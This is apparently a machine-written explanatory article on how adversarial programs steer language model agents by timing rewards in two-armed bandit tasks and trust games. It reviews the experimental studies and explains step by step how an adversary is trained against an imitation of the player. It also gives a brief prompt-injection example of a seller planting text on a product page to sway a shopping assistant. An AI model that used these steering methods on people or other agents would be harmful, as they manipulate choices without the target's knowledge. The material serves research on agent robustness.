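# How Manipulated Feedback Steers Language Model Agents in Bandit Tasks and Trust Games

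## The two tasks and what the manipulator controls

A language model agent is a language model, such as GPT-4, that a program repeatedly prompts to choose an action. After each choice, the program reports the outcome, and the next prompt includes the history so far. The agent can learn from these outcomes, so whoever decides them has some influence over what it does next. Researchers study feedback manipulation in small games from psychology and economics, where they can record every reward and choice.

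The most direct evidence on language models comes from *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained programs to steer four models released between 2022 and 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3) in two games. In the two-armed bandit task, the agent chooses a hundred times between two options that sometimes give a reward. In the multi-round trust game, it decides ten times how much money to hand to a partner. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan originally built the method to steer people, in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020).

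### One trial of the bandit task

The bandit task is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines that pay at different, unknown rates, and can learn which is worth playing only by trying them. In the formal problem, each option is an arm, and the chance that an arm pays on a given trial is its reward probability. The player sees what the chosen arm paid but not what the other arms would have paid, and the whole attack depends on this missing information.

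Language models receive the task as a story about space travel. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, print a full prompt. It opens with a standing instruction that the model is a space explorer who visits either Planet X or Planet Y in each round and tries to find as much gold as possible. The explorer does not know each planet's chance of gold at the start but can learn from earlier visits. A record of those visits follows. In the printed example, the model found 100 gold coins on Planet X in trial 1, then nothing on Planet X in trial 2 or on Planet Y in trial 3. The prompt ends with a question about where to go in trial 4, followed by the word "Planet", which the model completes with a letter. Wang and colleagues limited the answer to a single token (the small unit of text a model produces at each step) and scored anything other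 than X or Y as a visit without reward.

By trial 100, the list has 99 entries, and the agent has nothing else to base its choice on. Without the list, it would be in the same position as at trial 1, because its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change during the task. In-context learning is this kind of adaptation to a history in the prompt, without any change to the weights.

Exploration means choosing an arm to learn more about it, and exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best so far. After the three trials above, an agent that exploits chooses X again, since X gave a reward on one of its two trials. An agent that explores tries Y again, because even an arm that gives a reward three times in four will give none on the first try a quarter of the time. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model* (2025) tests exploitation and exploration separately. For exploitation,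 the prompt contains a history of situations, actions and rewards, and the model must name the best action in a new situation. For exploration, the model suggests which actions from a very large set are worth trying.

Regret is the reward an agent would have collected by always choosing the best single arm in hindsight, minus the reward it did collect. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) also gives the best fixed arm as the typical benchmark. Suppose that planet X pays on 75 percent of trials and planet Y on 25 percent, as in one of Wang and colleagues' conditions. Choosing X every time brings about 75 rewards in 100 trials. An agent that alternates between the planets collects about 37.5 rewards from X and 12.5 from Y, for a total of 50, so its regret is about 25. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.15 rewards in this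 condition when the researchers set its sampling to be as predictable as possible, so its regret was a little under two.

In the runs without an adversary, Zhang and colleagues gave both planets the same 25 percent chance of reward, so a lasting preference for one came from the agent's own habits or from luck in the early trials.

### The rules of the trust game

In the trust game, the language model agent always plays the investor, and the feedback comes from a second player, the trustee. The investor receives 20 monetary units at the start of each of ten rounds and sends any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples the sum sent. The trustee returns some share of the tripled sum, called the repayment share, and keeps the rest. Before each decision, the agent reads a summary of what it invested, what the trustee did and what the exchange earned in the earlier rounds.

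Take an investment of 10 units. The trustee receives 30. If the trustee returns half, the investor ends the round with the 10 it kept plus 15, which makes 25, and the trustee has 15. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor has 10 and the trustee 30. In general, for an investment *I* and a repayment share *p*:

investor's earnings = 20 − *I* + 3*pI*

trustee's earnings = 3*I*(1 − *p*)

The investor gains from investing only when *p* is above one third. In the experiments the trustee could return a share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, so only the shares of 50 percent or more gave the investor a profit. Even a return of 25 percent loses the investor a quarter of what it sent, while a return of 50 percent earns it a profit of half that amount.

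The share the trustee must return to equalise earnings depends on how much the investor sends. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee has to return a third, which leaves both players with 20. Dezfouli and colleagues describe a trustee trained for fairness that returned around 30 percent at this level. If the investor sends less than 5 units, no repayment can equalise the round, because the investor has kept more than 15 and the trustee has less than 15 even if it returns nothing. If the investor sends all 20 units and the trustee returns half, both earn 30, the highest equal payoff possible. Over ten rounds, an investor who never sends anything is certain to earn 200. Full cooperation would earn the investor 300, but the extra 100 depends on what the trustee returns.

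### What the adversary may touch

The manipulator in these experiments is a program called the adversary. In the bandit task, it decides on each trial whether X, Y, both or neither will give a reward. In the trust game, it plays the trustee and decides what share to repay. It can track the agent's past choices and time its moves in response, but it cannot change the agent's weights, rewrite the instructions or choose for the agent.

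The manipulator also doesn't need to lie. In Dezfouli and colleagues' task, the adversary assigned the rewards before each choice, and the player received exactly what was assigned, so every line in the player's history was true. An accurate history can still mislead, because the player sees only one arm at a time. The invented case below continues the example prompt by one trial and adds what the agent cannot see.

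| Trial | Gold on X? | Gold on Y? | Agent visits | What the history shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | X | X, 100 coins |
| 2 | no | yes | X | X, nothing |
| 3 | no | no | Y | Y, nothing |
| 4 | yes | yes | X | X, 100 coins |

Both planets held gold twice, but the agent's history shows gold on two of its three visits to X and none on Y. An agent that learns sensibly from this history will prefer X, and each time it visits X again, it won't see any gold on Y.

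Chen and colleagues list the source of the rewards as a separate component of any bandit problem. Rewards may follow fixed probabilities, drift over time or come from an adversary, and an algorithm's guarantees depend on which of these holds. In the instruction that Wang and colleagues print, each planet has a probability of gold. An agent that takes this literally will look for that probability, but no fixed probability exists when an adversary sets the rewards.

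A more familiar way to attack an agent is to plant instructions in the material it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a malicious seller who embeds adversarial text or images in a product page to make a shopping assistant more likely to recommend the product. A filter or an attentive person can in principle find the planted material, because it does not belong on the page. Manipulated feedback consists of entries such as "found nothing", which an honest task also produces, so any trace of the manipulation lies in their timing over many trials. The feedback attack is also much more limited, because it takes many rounds and can only shift an agent among options it already has, whereas a planted instruction can direct the agent to do something entirely new in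 one step.

Outsiders can manipulate this kind of feedback in ordinary commerce. A purchasing agent might learn from customer ratings, which sellers sometimes buy. A pricing agent might learn from sales figures, which a competitor can change by placing or withholding orders. An agent that chooses among web services learns from the results those services return. These examples are illustrations, as Zhang and colleagues tested their adversaries only in the two games.

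### Why the adversary has a budget

With no limit on rewards, the adversary in the bandit task could easily succeed by putting gold on the target arm (Planet X, the option it wants the agent to choose) on every trial and never on the other arm. Any agent that learned at all would settle on X. Since X would then be the better planet, the experiment would show only that the agent responds to rewards.

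Dezfouli and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a reward budget, which Zhang and colleagues kept. Over 100 trials, the adversary must assign exactly 25 rewards to each arm, but it controls when to assign them. The task enforces the budget. Once an arm has had its 25 rewards, it gets no more, and if an arm has as many rewards outstanding as there are trials left, it gets one on every remaining trial.

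Regret can be zero even when the adversary has steered the agent to the target arm on every trial. Each arm has a budget of 25 rewards, so an agent that chooses the same arm on all 100 trials earns 25, the same as the best single arm, whatever the schedule. Since regret does not reflect this kind of manipulation, the studies measure success by the target rate, the share of trials on which the agent chooses the target arm. A player with no preference scores 50 percent.

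The rule of 25 and 25 comes from research on people. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) wanted to compare two ways of influencing decisions. Choice architecture, a term from the economist Richard Thaler, relies on qualitative principles of psychology, such as the principle that first impressions stick. Choice engineering, as they use the term, relies on quantitative models of choice for the same purpose. If rewards were unlimited, it would be enough to know that people repeat choices that are rewarded, and there would be no point in comparing the two approaches. When the number of rewards is fixed, the whole problem is when to give them. They give the everyday example of a seminar organiser who has a few especially interesting guest lecturers and must spread them over the term so that students keep attending.

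The budget allows about 6 × 10^46 possible schedules. Dan and Loewenstein compared several on a simulated player that follows Q-learning, a standard model in which the player keeps an estimate of each option's value and more often picks the option with the higher estimate. The player chose the target 55 percent of the time under a schedule based on the first-impressions principle, which put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end. That rose to 64 percent with a schedule optimised for the Q-learning model, and to 70 percent with a dynamic schedule, which set each trial's rewards based on the player's earlier choices. With schedules optimised for a different model of choice, the same player chose the target only 53 percent (fixed in advance) and 52 percent (dynamic) of the time, so most of the engineer's advantage came from knowing how the player learns.

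Dan and Loewenstein then opened the task to competitors, who submitted schedules and algorithms for a trial on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their algorithm did best, with an average target rate of 69.8 percent. It rewarded target choices at regular, slowly lengthening intervals and stopped the pattern whenever a participant tried the other side. It assigned the other side's rewards to trials where the participant seemed committed to the target, and left any remaining rewards for the end. Under this algorithm, a strong preference was associated with fewer rewards. Participants who divided their choices nearly evenly collected 28 on average, more than either side alone could provide, while the rest collected 24.6.

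The published accounts of the competition disagree about what it showed. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues started from a hunch that people like regularity, and they count their result in favour of qualitative approaches. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' own article, concludes that choice engineering was the most successful method. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a flexible model to recorded choices and trained the adversary against that model, which requires neither a hunch nor a ready-made theory of learning. Zhang and colleagues did the same with language models.

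## How language models learn from rewards when nobody manipulates them

An adversary that works only through rewards depends on how the agent responds to them. In the studies below, nobody arranges the rewards to steer the model, so its choices reflect how it learns by default. The results mostly show that language models keep choosing an option that has given them rewards. They differ on how well the models detect that another option has become better.

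### A learning model in two equations

Several of these studies describe behaviour with a model from psychology that works like Q-learning and has two equations. The first, the Rescorla-Wagner update, corrects the estimated value of an option after each outcome:

*V* ← *V* + *A*(*r* − *V*)

*V* is the estimated value, *r* is the reward just received, and the prediction error, *r* − *V*, is the difference between them. The learning rate *A*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects. In the basic version, the agent updates only the value of the option it chose.

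An agent with a learning rate of 0.2 might start with both planets valued at 0 and count gold as 1 and an empty visit as 0. Finding gold on Planet X raises the value of X to 0.2. An empty visit then lowers it to 0.16, and a second find raises it to about 0.33. With a learning rate of 1, the value would always equal the latest outcome. With a learning rate of 0.01, three visits would hardly change the value.

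The second equation, the softmax choice rule, turns the values into a probability of choosing each option. For two planets it is:

P(choose X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*τ*(*V*(X) − *V*(Y))))

The inverse temperature *τ* sets how consistently the agent picks the planet with the higher value. If X has a value of 0.2 and Y has a value of 0, an agent with an inverse temperature of 1 chooses X 55 percent of the time. At 5 that rises to 73 percent, and at 50 the agent almost always chooses X. When the two values are equal, the agent chooses at random, however high *τ* is. Researchers estimate *τ* from an agent's choices. It is separate from the temperature setting used to sample a language model's words.

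ALPN Lab's teaching page *Implementing the Rescorla-Wagner model in Stan* uses the update to represent the hidden learning process and the softmax rule to translate it into observable choices. Fitting the model means searching for the learning rate and inverse temperature that make the recorded choices most likely.

Two simpler measures can be calculated without fitting a model. Win-stay is how often the agent repeats a choice after a reward, and lose-shift is how often it changes its choice after no reward or a loss. A low lose-shift rate can come from a low learning rate, so that a bad outcome barely changes the agent's values. It can also come from an agent that updates its values properly but has such a high inverse temperature that it keeps choosing an option whose value is only slightly higher.

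### Two planets with fixed chances of gold

In their March 2026 study of rigidity, Wang and colleagues gave the space-explorer task to GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek. Each model played 200 runs of 100 trials in every condition. Planet X had gold on 75 percent of trials and Planet Y on 25 percent in the unequal condition, while both had gold on 25 percent in the equal condition.

When the two planets were equal, human players in earlier data made 49 percent of their visits to X on average, with a standard deviation of 18 points between players. Under one setting, DeepSeek visited almost only one planet in nearly every run, choosing X in about half of the runs and Y in the other half. Its average was therefore 50 percent, but the standard deviation between runs was 45 points, close to the largest possible value of 50.

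Wang and colleagues call a run stubborn if at least 80 percent of its visits go to the same planet. The table shows the results under the most predictable sampling.

| | DeepSeek | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal planets: lose-shift | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Equal planets: share of stubborn runs | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Unequal planets: lose-shift | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Unequal planets: share of visits to the better planet | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

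On the first trial, the models almost always chose X, which the prompt names first, but many runs ended on Y. A run with equal planets has about 75 unrewarded visits, so a lose-shift rate of 0.03 means about two changes of planet in 100 trials. Most of these changes probably came early, so the first few rewards matter most for steering such an agent. After a warm-up period, DeepSeek and Gemini visited only one planet in 62 to 67 percent of their runs, compared with 33 to 43 percent for GPT-4.1.

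This habit did not reduce the models' rewards in the equal condition, where they collected about 25, as any player would. But they could not know that the planets were equal, and a planet that is empty on three visits out of four gives a player good reason to try the other one. In the unequal condition, staying put was mostly the right policy, since one empty visit to a planet that usually gives a reward means little. The models' weakness was committing to a planet about as firmly on poor evidence as on good evidence.

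Wang and colleagues also varied how the program sampled the models' answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures give less probable tokens a better chance. Top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The researchers tested four combinations: temperature 0 with top-p 0.5, temperature 1 with top-p 0.5, temperature 1 with top-p 1, and temperature 2 with top-p 1.

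Only two of the four settings test the effect of chance, because in the two with a top-p of 0.5 the model should pick its favoured planet nearly every time. If the answer is almost certain to be X or Y, one of the two letters has at least half of the probability, and a top-p of 0.5 discards the other.

At temperature 2 with equal planets, DeepSeek left a planet after 9 percent of its rewarded visits and Gemini-2.5 after 13 percent, which they had almost never done under the most predictable setting. But DeepSeek stayed after about 85 percent of empty visits after the warm-up. The effect was limited partly because doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds between two answers, so a model that gives X a probability of 99.9 percent at temperature 1 still gives it about 97 percent at temperature 2.

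Gemini-2.5 was much less stable in the unequal condition at temperature 2. It left after 51 percent of its empty visits and 32 percent of its rewarded ones, and its average fell from 74 rewards to 50, which is what alternating between the planets would earn. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid answers, which made up about 2 percent of the total. Two invalid answers in a hundred can directly remove at most two rewards, so they cannot account for a loss of 24. Gemini also made about a third of its visits to the worse planet. The added randomness made it change planets more often without making those changes useful as exploration.

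### Testing the fitted model

To explain the stubborn runs, Wang and colleagues fitted the two equations to the models' choices. The typical learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal planets. With equal planets, the inverse temperatures were between 4.998 and 4.999, just below the researchers' cap of 5. The researchers conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, and they regard the near-maximum estimates as a real property of the models.

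When the estimated inverse temperature is at its upper limit of 5, the fit shows only that the best-fitting value is at least 5. That limit appears too low to explain how rarely DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets after an empty visit. A planet that gives a reward on a quarter of visits has an average estimated value of about 0.25. If the other planet's value is still zero, which is the best case for staying, the gap of 0.25 multiplied by 5 is 1.25, and the softmax rule gives a 22 percent chance of leaving. An empty visit lowers the planet's value a little, so the lose-shift rate should be higher still. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 left after only 3 percent of empty visits. To match that rate at the limit of 5, the typical gap would have to be about 0.7, which a planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time cannot sustain.

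The capped model fits better when the planets are unequal. At the estimated learning rates, an empty visit lowers a value near 0.75 to between 0.50 and 0.62, which gives a lose-shift rate of about 4 to 8 percent. The observed rates were 1 to 10 percent. The capped model therefore fails mainly in the equal condition, where the tendency to stay after an empty visit most needs explaining.

These calculations count gold as 1 and an empty visit as 0. Wang and colleagues do not state which numbers they used in the fit, but the obvious alternatives do not match their results. If gold counted as 100, as in the prompt, the value of a planet that yields gold a quarter of the time would settle near 25. An inverse temperature of only 0.14 would then produce 3 percent switching, and nothing would have pushed the estimates up to 5. If gold counted as 1 and an empty visit as −1, the same planet's value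 would sink to −0.5, below the zero of an unvisited planet, and an agent that strictly followed its values would keep leaving it.

One possible fix is to remove the cap on the inverse temperature. Suppose an agent with an unlimited inverse temperature starts on X. It chooses at random until it finds gold, because both planets' values are zero. After the first find, that planet's value stays higher permanently, since empty visits shrink it but never bring it to zero. The agent therefore never returns to the other planet to check it for gold.

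With equal planets, this agent makes three empty visits on average before its first find and changes planet after half of them, which gives 1.5 changes per run and a lose-shift rate of 0.02. It settles on X in 62.5 percent of runs. Gemini-2.5 comes close under the most predictable setting, with a lose-shift rate of 0.03 and 61 percent of its visits on X. However, the agent would never move again after its first find, while at least a third of the real runs included visits to both planets after the warm-up.

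The other repair is to add a tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its outcome, which psychologists call perseveration. In the softmax rule, this is a bonus for the planet just visited, added to the weighted difference in values. A bonus of 3.5 would bring switching down to 3 percent even if the planets had equal values.

Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, compared 21 models, some with a term for repeating earlier choices and some without. They fitted the models to the choices of people and of recurrent neural networks (networks that carry information forward from one trial to the next) in a four-armed bandit task with drifting rewards. Both people and networks repeated earlier choices more than their learned values could explain, the networks more strongly. Tuzsus and colleagues point out that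 ignoring repetition distorts other estimates. For example, an agent that repeats itself out of habit can appear to avoid uncertain options on purpose.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a repetition term might show whether their high inverse temperatures are real. Trials before the first reward would help distinguish strict reliance on learned values from a habit of repeating choices. After an unrewarded first choice of X, an agent guided strictly by values would have no reason to prefer X and would switch half the time, while one with a strong repetition habit would stay with X. The published averages combine these early trials with the rest.

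An agent that strictly follows its value estimates settles on the first planet that gives a reward, so a manipulator would want the target planet to be the first to give one. An agent that mainly repeats its earlier choices is influenced more by its first choice than by its first reward, and later rewards change its behavior less.

### When the better planet changes

When the chances of winning are fixed, repeating the same choice is often sensible, so it reveals little about whether a model can adapt when they change. Wang, Ward and Zhang's April 2026 follow-up, *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, tested newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2) on a task in which the better of two planets, E and V, changes without notice. Each visit won or lost 100 coins. The prompt warned that the better planet might change several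 times and that even the better one would sometimes cause a loss. The models had to answer with a single letter.

The task moved between three hidden states. In one, planet E won 80 percent of the time and planet V 20 percent. In another, the chances were reversed, and in the remaining state both planets won half the time. The state changed as soon as seven of the last ten choices matched the state's designated target, or after 16 trials otherwise. On the fixed schedule, the states followed a set order. On the random schedule, the task drew the next state at random from the other two. Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials on each schedule.

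Each cell in the table gives the figure for the fixed schedule first and the random schedule second. The human figures come from earlier data on a reversal task.

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose-shift | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Perseveration length (trials) | 19.6 / 27.4 | 7.2 / 10.1 | 7.3 / 10.9 | 2.9 |
| Wins in 250 trials (models only) | 84 / 118 | 126 / 136 | 120 / 131 | n/a |
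| Learning rate for gains | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.76 |
| Inverse temperature | 3.3 / 7.5 | 7.4 / 8.5 | 5.9 / 7.0 | 1.3 |

All three models repeated a choice after more than 93 percent of their wins. DeepSeek-V3.2 switched after about 4 percent of its losses, while Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 switched after more than 20 percent. People switched after half of their losses. When the better planet changed, people typically chose the new one within one trial, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 needed three to seven trials.

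The perseveration lengths should be interpreted with care. Wang and colleagues count how many trials in a row an agent stays with the previously better planet after a change. No state lasts longer than 16 trials, so DeepSeek's averages of 20 and 27 are possible only if the count continues into later states, where the old planet may have become the better one again. The random schedule can also go from a state that favours E to the tied state and back to one that favours E. An agent that correctly stays on E would still count as perseverating under the printed definition.

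Perseveration rose on the random schedule, even though DeepSeek's regret in the trials after a change fell from 812 coins to 460. Wang and colleagues interpret the longer perseveration as stronger commitment in an unpredictable environment, but part of it may come from how they counted it. The large gap between DeepSeek and the other two models does not depend on the counting method, because it appears on both schedules and agrees with the models' lose-shift rates.

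An agent that chose planets at random would win 125 of 250 trials on average, because the two planets' chances of winning average 50 percent in every state. Gemini's best average was only 11 wins higher, and DeepSeek's 84 wins on the fixed schedule were 41 fewer than chance. The task leaves little room for improvement because the state changes soon after an agent has caught up with it, and an agent that catches up late can spend much of the next state choosing the wrong planet too.

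The researchers fitted a version of the Rescorla-Wagner update with separate learning rates for gains and losses, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Suppose an agent values a planet at 0.5 and then loses there, which makes the prediction error −1.5. With DeepSeek's loss learning rate of 0.026 on the fixed schedule, the value falls only to about 0.46. With the human rate of 0.755, it falls to −0.63, so the planet looks bad after a single loss. Gemini learned about equally from gains and losses, so its persistence in the fit must come mainly from a high inverse temperature.

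Wang and colleagues also tried a version of the learning model in which an outcome on one planet moves the other planet's value in the opposite direction. In this version, Gemini's inverse temperature on the fixed schedule dropped from 7.4 to 4.7, and its learning rate for losses dropped from 0.26 to 0.14. The researchers warn that anything that makes choices consistent can raise the inverse temperature, including a habit of repeating choices, which neither version models. DeepSeek's learning rate for losses stayed between 0.02 and 0.03 in both versions, so its weak response to losses is the firmer finding, although a habit of repeating choices could also explain it.

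### Tests in which models adapt quickly

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They used three psychological tests to compare GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people, 120 for each test.

One of the tests, the Iowa Gambling Task, is a bandit task with four decks of cards. Two decks give large rewards but larger penalties in the long run, and the other two give smaller rewards but a net gain. Over 80 rounds, all five models preferred the good decks more consistently than people did. The models also had higher fitted learning rates than people. In this fit, the learning rate multiplies the old value, so a rate close to 1, such as DeepSeek-R1's 0.98, means that the agent retains nearly everything from the past. The rate doesn't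 measure how quickly an agent corrects its estimates, so the higher rates don't contradict the slow learning in the planet tasks.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task tests whether players notice a change of rule. In each of 64 rounds, the player matches an item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number, without knowing which of these counts. The player then learns whether the match was correct. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice. Four of the five models made significantly more correct matches than people and came close to the best possible strategy, while DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as people. The four stronger models' errors came more often from sticking to the old rule than from random mistakes, but the reverse was true of people.

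In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), a single error was also enough to change the models' behaviour. Language models and people did a reversal task in which a player can infer from one failed response that the other associations have changed too. On the trial after the error, the models were right about 80 percent of the time and people more than 90 percent. In sessions without this inference, both groups relearned the associations gradually.

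Part of the disagreement arises because an error is stronger evidence in one task than in the other. In card sorting, a failed match proves that the player used the wrong rule. But a planet that gives a reward 80 percent of the time still gives none on about one visit in five, so a player needs several losses to tell a change from bad luck. A model could therefore be very good at following clear feedback and still adapt slowly when feedback is noisy. The adversary's feedback in the bandit task is also noisy, because an unrewarded choice never proves that the agent chose badly.

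The instructions also differed. Li and colleagues told players that the rule changed periodically and that errors were a sign to adjust. Wang and colleagues also warned of changes in their April prompt, but they added that losses happen even on the better planet, which gives a model a reason to stay after a loss. The March prompt contained no warning of changes, and none occurred.

Li and colleagues also had the models write down a reason before each choice, and the card-sorting prompt repeated those reasons in later rounds. Both planet studies limited each answer to one character. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) ran card sorting without asking for reasoning. Although the instructions said the rule would change, their six open models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, matched only 27 to 44 percent of cards correctly, compared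 with 70 to 80 percent for people in earlier research. The lack of reasoning may not be the only cause, because these models were different from those in the favourable study and some were much smaller.

Comparing the same models at different levels of reasoning gives better evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, asked models to sample from four buttons and then name the one that usually turned red. More extensive reasoning improved their use of the evidence and tended to reduce their habit of pressing the same button again. In one game, the evidence shifted from one button to another around the eleventh round. The open model gpt-oss-20b followed the shift at high reasoning effort but stayed with its early favourite at low effort. Reasoning helped much less with deciding which button to sample next, the decision that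 in a bandit task determines whether an agent learns what rewards the other arm gives. All models remained worse at this than people.

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) found that tool-using agents do not always adapt to change, even when they are allowed to reason. The agents had several groups of equivalent software tools. Only one group worked at any time, and Ye changed which one without telling them. The models ran at medium reasoning effort where the provider allowed it, and a failed call clearly showed that the tool no longer worked. In 9 of 16 runs that ended with a change to a previously unused group, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still made at most a fifth of its calls to the working tools. GPT-5.5 also scored low on the main measure, the share of calls that went to the working group multiplied across all changes, but this was because it kept calling the other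 groups alongside the working one. It usually finished the task.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure. On the main measure, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models, MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, barely improved. The two stronger models could evidently switch but did not do so reliably without the instruction.

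The same instruction would work poorly in a bandit task, because the agent would leave a good planet after every empty visit. The agent would also be easy to steer, because an adversary could move it off an arm by withholding a single reward.

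## How the adversary is built and trained

A manipulator can plan the rewards by hand if it knows that an agent follows a simple rule, such as leaving an arm after every failure. Most players don't, and the two-equation learning model describes some of them badly. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore built an imitation of the player. They trained a small neural network, the learner model, on records of people playing a game in the ordinary way, so that it could predict each next choice. They then trained the adversary to steer the learner model, and finally used it on real people.

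The imitation is necessary because an adversary needs far more practice than people can provide. For each type of player in the bandit task, the researchers tried 18 combinations of training settings and checked each one at nine points during training, running 2,000 simulated games per check. The checks alone took 324,000 games of 100 trials each for every type of player.

### Recording ordinary play

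The learner model needs only a record of choices and the rewards that followed, so the method also works on a player whose inner workings are hidden. For the human version, the researchers used the choices of 484 people in a task designed by Dan and Loewenstein, who had released data of this kind to help competitors tune their models. The rewards followed various schedules that were fixed in advance and did not adapt to players' choices.

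Dezfouli and colleagues also built a version for artificial players whose learning rule they knew. They simulated 1,000 players that use Q-learning and gave the learner model only the players' choices and rewards. This version tests whether the method can find a weakness without a theory of how the player learns.

### The learner model

On each trial, the learner model takes in the player's previous choice and its reward, and produces a probability for each arm on the next trial. Between trials it keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that summarises the history so far. The researchers built it from gated recurrent units, a standard type of cell in recurrent networks. Each cell holds one number, *h*, and updates it on every trial:

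*h* ← *h* + *z*(*c* − *h*)

Here *c* is a candidate value that the network calculates from the latest choice, the latest reward and the current state. The gate *z*, between 0 and 1, sets how far the cell moves towards that candidate. The update has the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner update, with the gate in place of the learning rate. But the network recalculates the gate on every trial, so a reward can have a large effect in one situation and almost none in another. A cell can also track something other than value, such as how often the player has been alternating. The softmax rule then turns the cells' numbers into choice probabilities.

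Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It minimises a loss, summed over all players and trials:

loss = −Σ log P(the choice the player made)

If the network gave the actual choice a probability of 80 percent, that trial adds 0.22 to the loss. A probability of 50 percent adds 0.69 and one of 10 percent adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

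A network that trains for too long starts to memorise the recorded players. Dezfouli and colleagues guarded against this with tenfold cross-validation, in which they trained on nine tenths of the data, tested on the remaining tenth, and repeated this for every tenth. They used the results to decide when to stop training and whether to use three, five, eight or ten cells. Their supplement lists ten cells and 1,100 training steps for the model of people, and five cells and 46,700 steps for the model of Q-learners. Even with ten cells, the network has only a few hundred weights.

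The earlier study *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) shows why a flexible network can be worth using. In it, 101 people, some healthy and others with depression or bipolar disorder, chose between two buttons that occasionally earned a snack. The healthy people and those with depression were less likely to choose a button again just after it had earned them a snack. No setting of ordinary Q-learning can produce this pattern, because a reward always raises the value of the chosen button. A recurrent network trained on the same choices reproduced it, and predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than any of the simpler models. An adversary built on Q-learning would reward these players to keep them on the target, but the rewards would immediately drive some of them away.

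### Training against a frozen opponent

Once the learner model is ready, the researchers freeze its weights so that it stays a fixed imitation of the player while the adversary trains. The learner model still adapts within a game because each reward changes its internal state.

Before each trial, the bandit adversary receives:

- the learner model's internal state
- the probability that the learner model gives to each arm
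- the trial number
- the number of rewards already assigned to each arm.

The probabilities follow from the internal state, but supplying them separately speeds up training. The adversary then picks one of four reward assignments (both arms, only the first, only the second, or neither). It earns its own reward each time the learner model chooses the target.

The player chooses before seeing the outcome, so the assignment on a given trial can affect only later choices. On the last trial the four assignments are equally good, but on earlier trials the adversary has to weigh consequences that may last for the rest of the game. This is why Dezfouli and colleagues treated the problem as one of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of decisions.

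They used deep Q-learning, which extends the Q-learning idea with a neural network that estimates the value of each possible decision. Here the adversary is doing the learning, and its decisions are reward assignments. Leaving aside the discount that such algorithms usually apply to later rewards, training moves each estimate towards this sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) → *r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of making assignment *a* in situation *s*. It should equal the adversary's own reward on this trial, *r*, plus the value of the best assignment *a*′ in the next situation, *s*′. Because each estimate depends on the next one, information about the end of the game gradually reaches the estimates for the beginning. The network has two layers of 128 units and an output layer of four, one for each assignment. During training it stores past trials and learns from them repeatedly.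 It also makes random assignments on between 1 and 20 percent of trials, depending on the settings, to learn their effects.

Suppose the learner model predicts a 90 percent chance that the player will choose the target. If the adversary then puts a reward on the other arm, the player will miss it nine times out of ten. Out of 25 rewards placed at such moments, the player would receive 2.5 on average, compared with 12.5 if it divided its choices evenly. The adversary can therefore use up the other arm's budget while the player receives few of those rewards, but only after it has made the player prefer the target.

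The task itself enforces the budget, so training needs no penalty for breaking it. But if the adversary has put no rewards on the other arm by trial 75, a player who tries that arm afterwards will be rewarded every time. Delaying those rewards is therefore safe only if the player has stopped exploring.

### Closed-loop and open-loop adversaries

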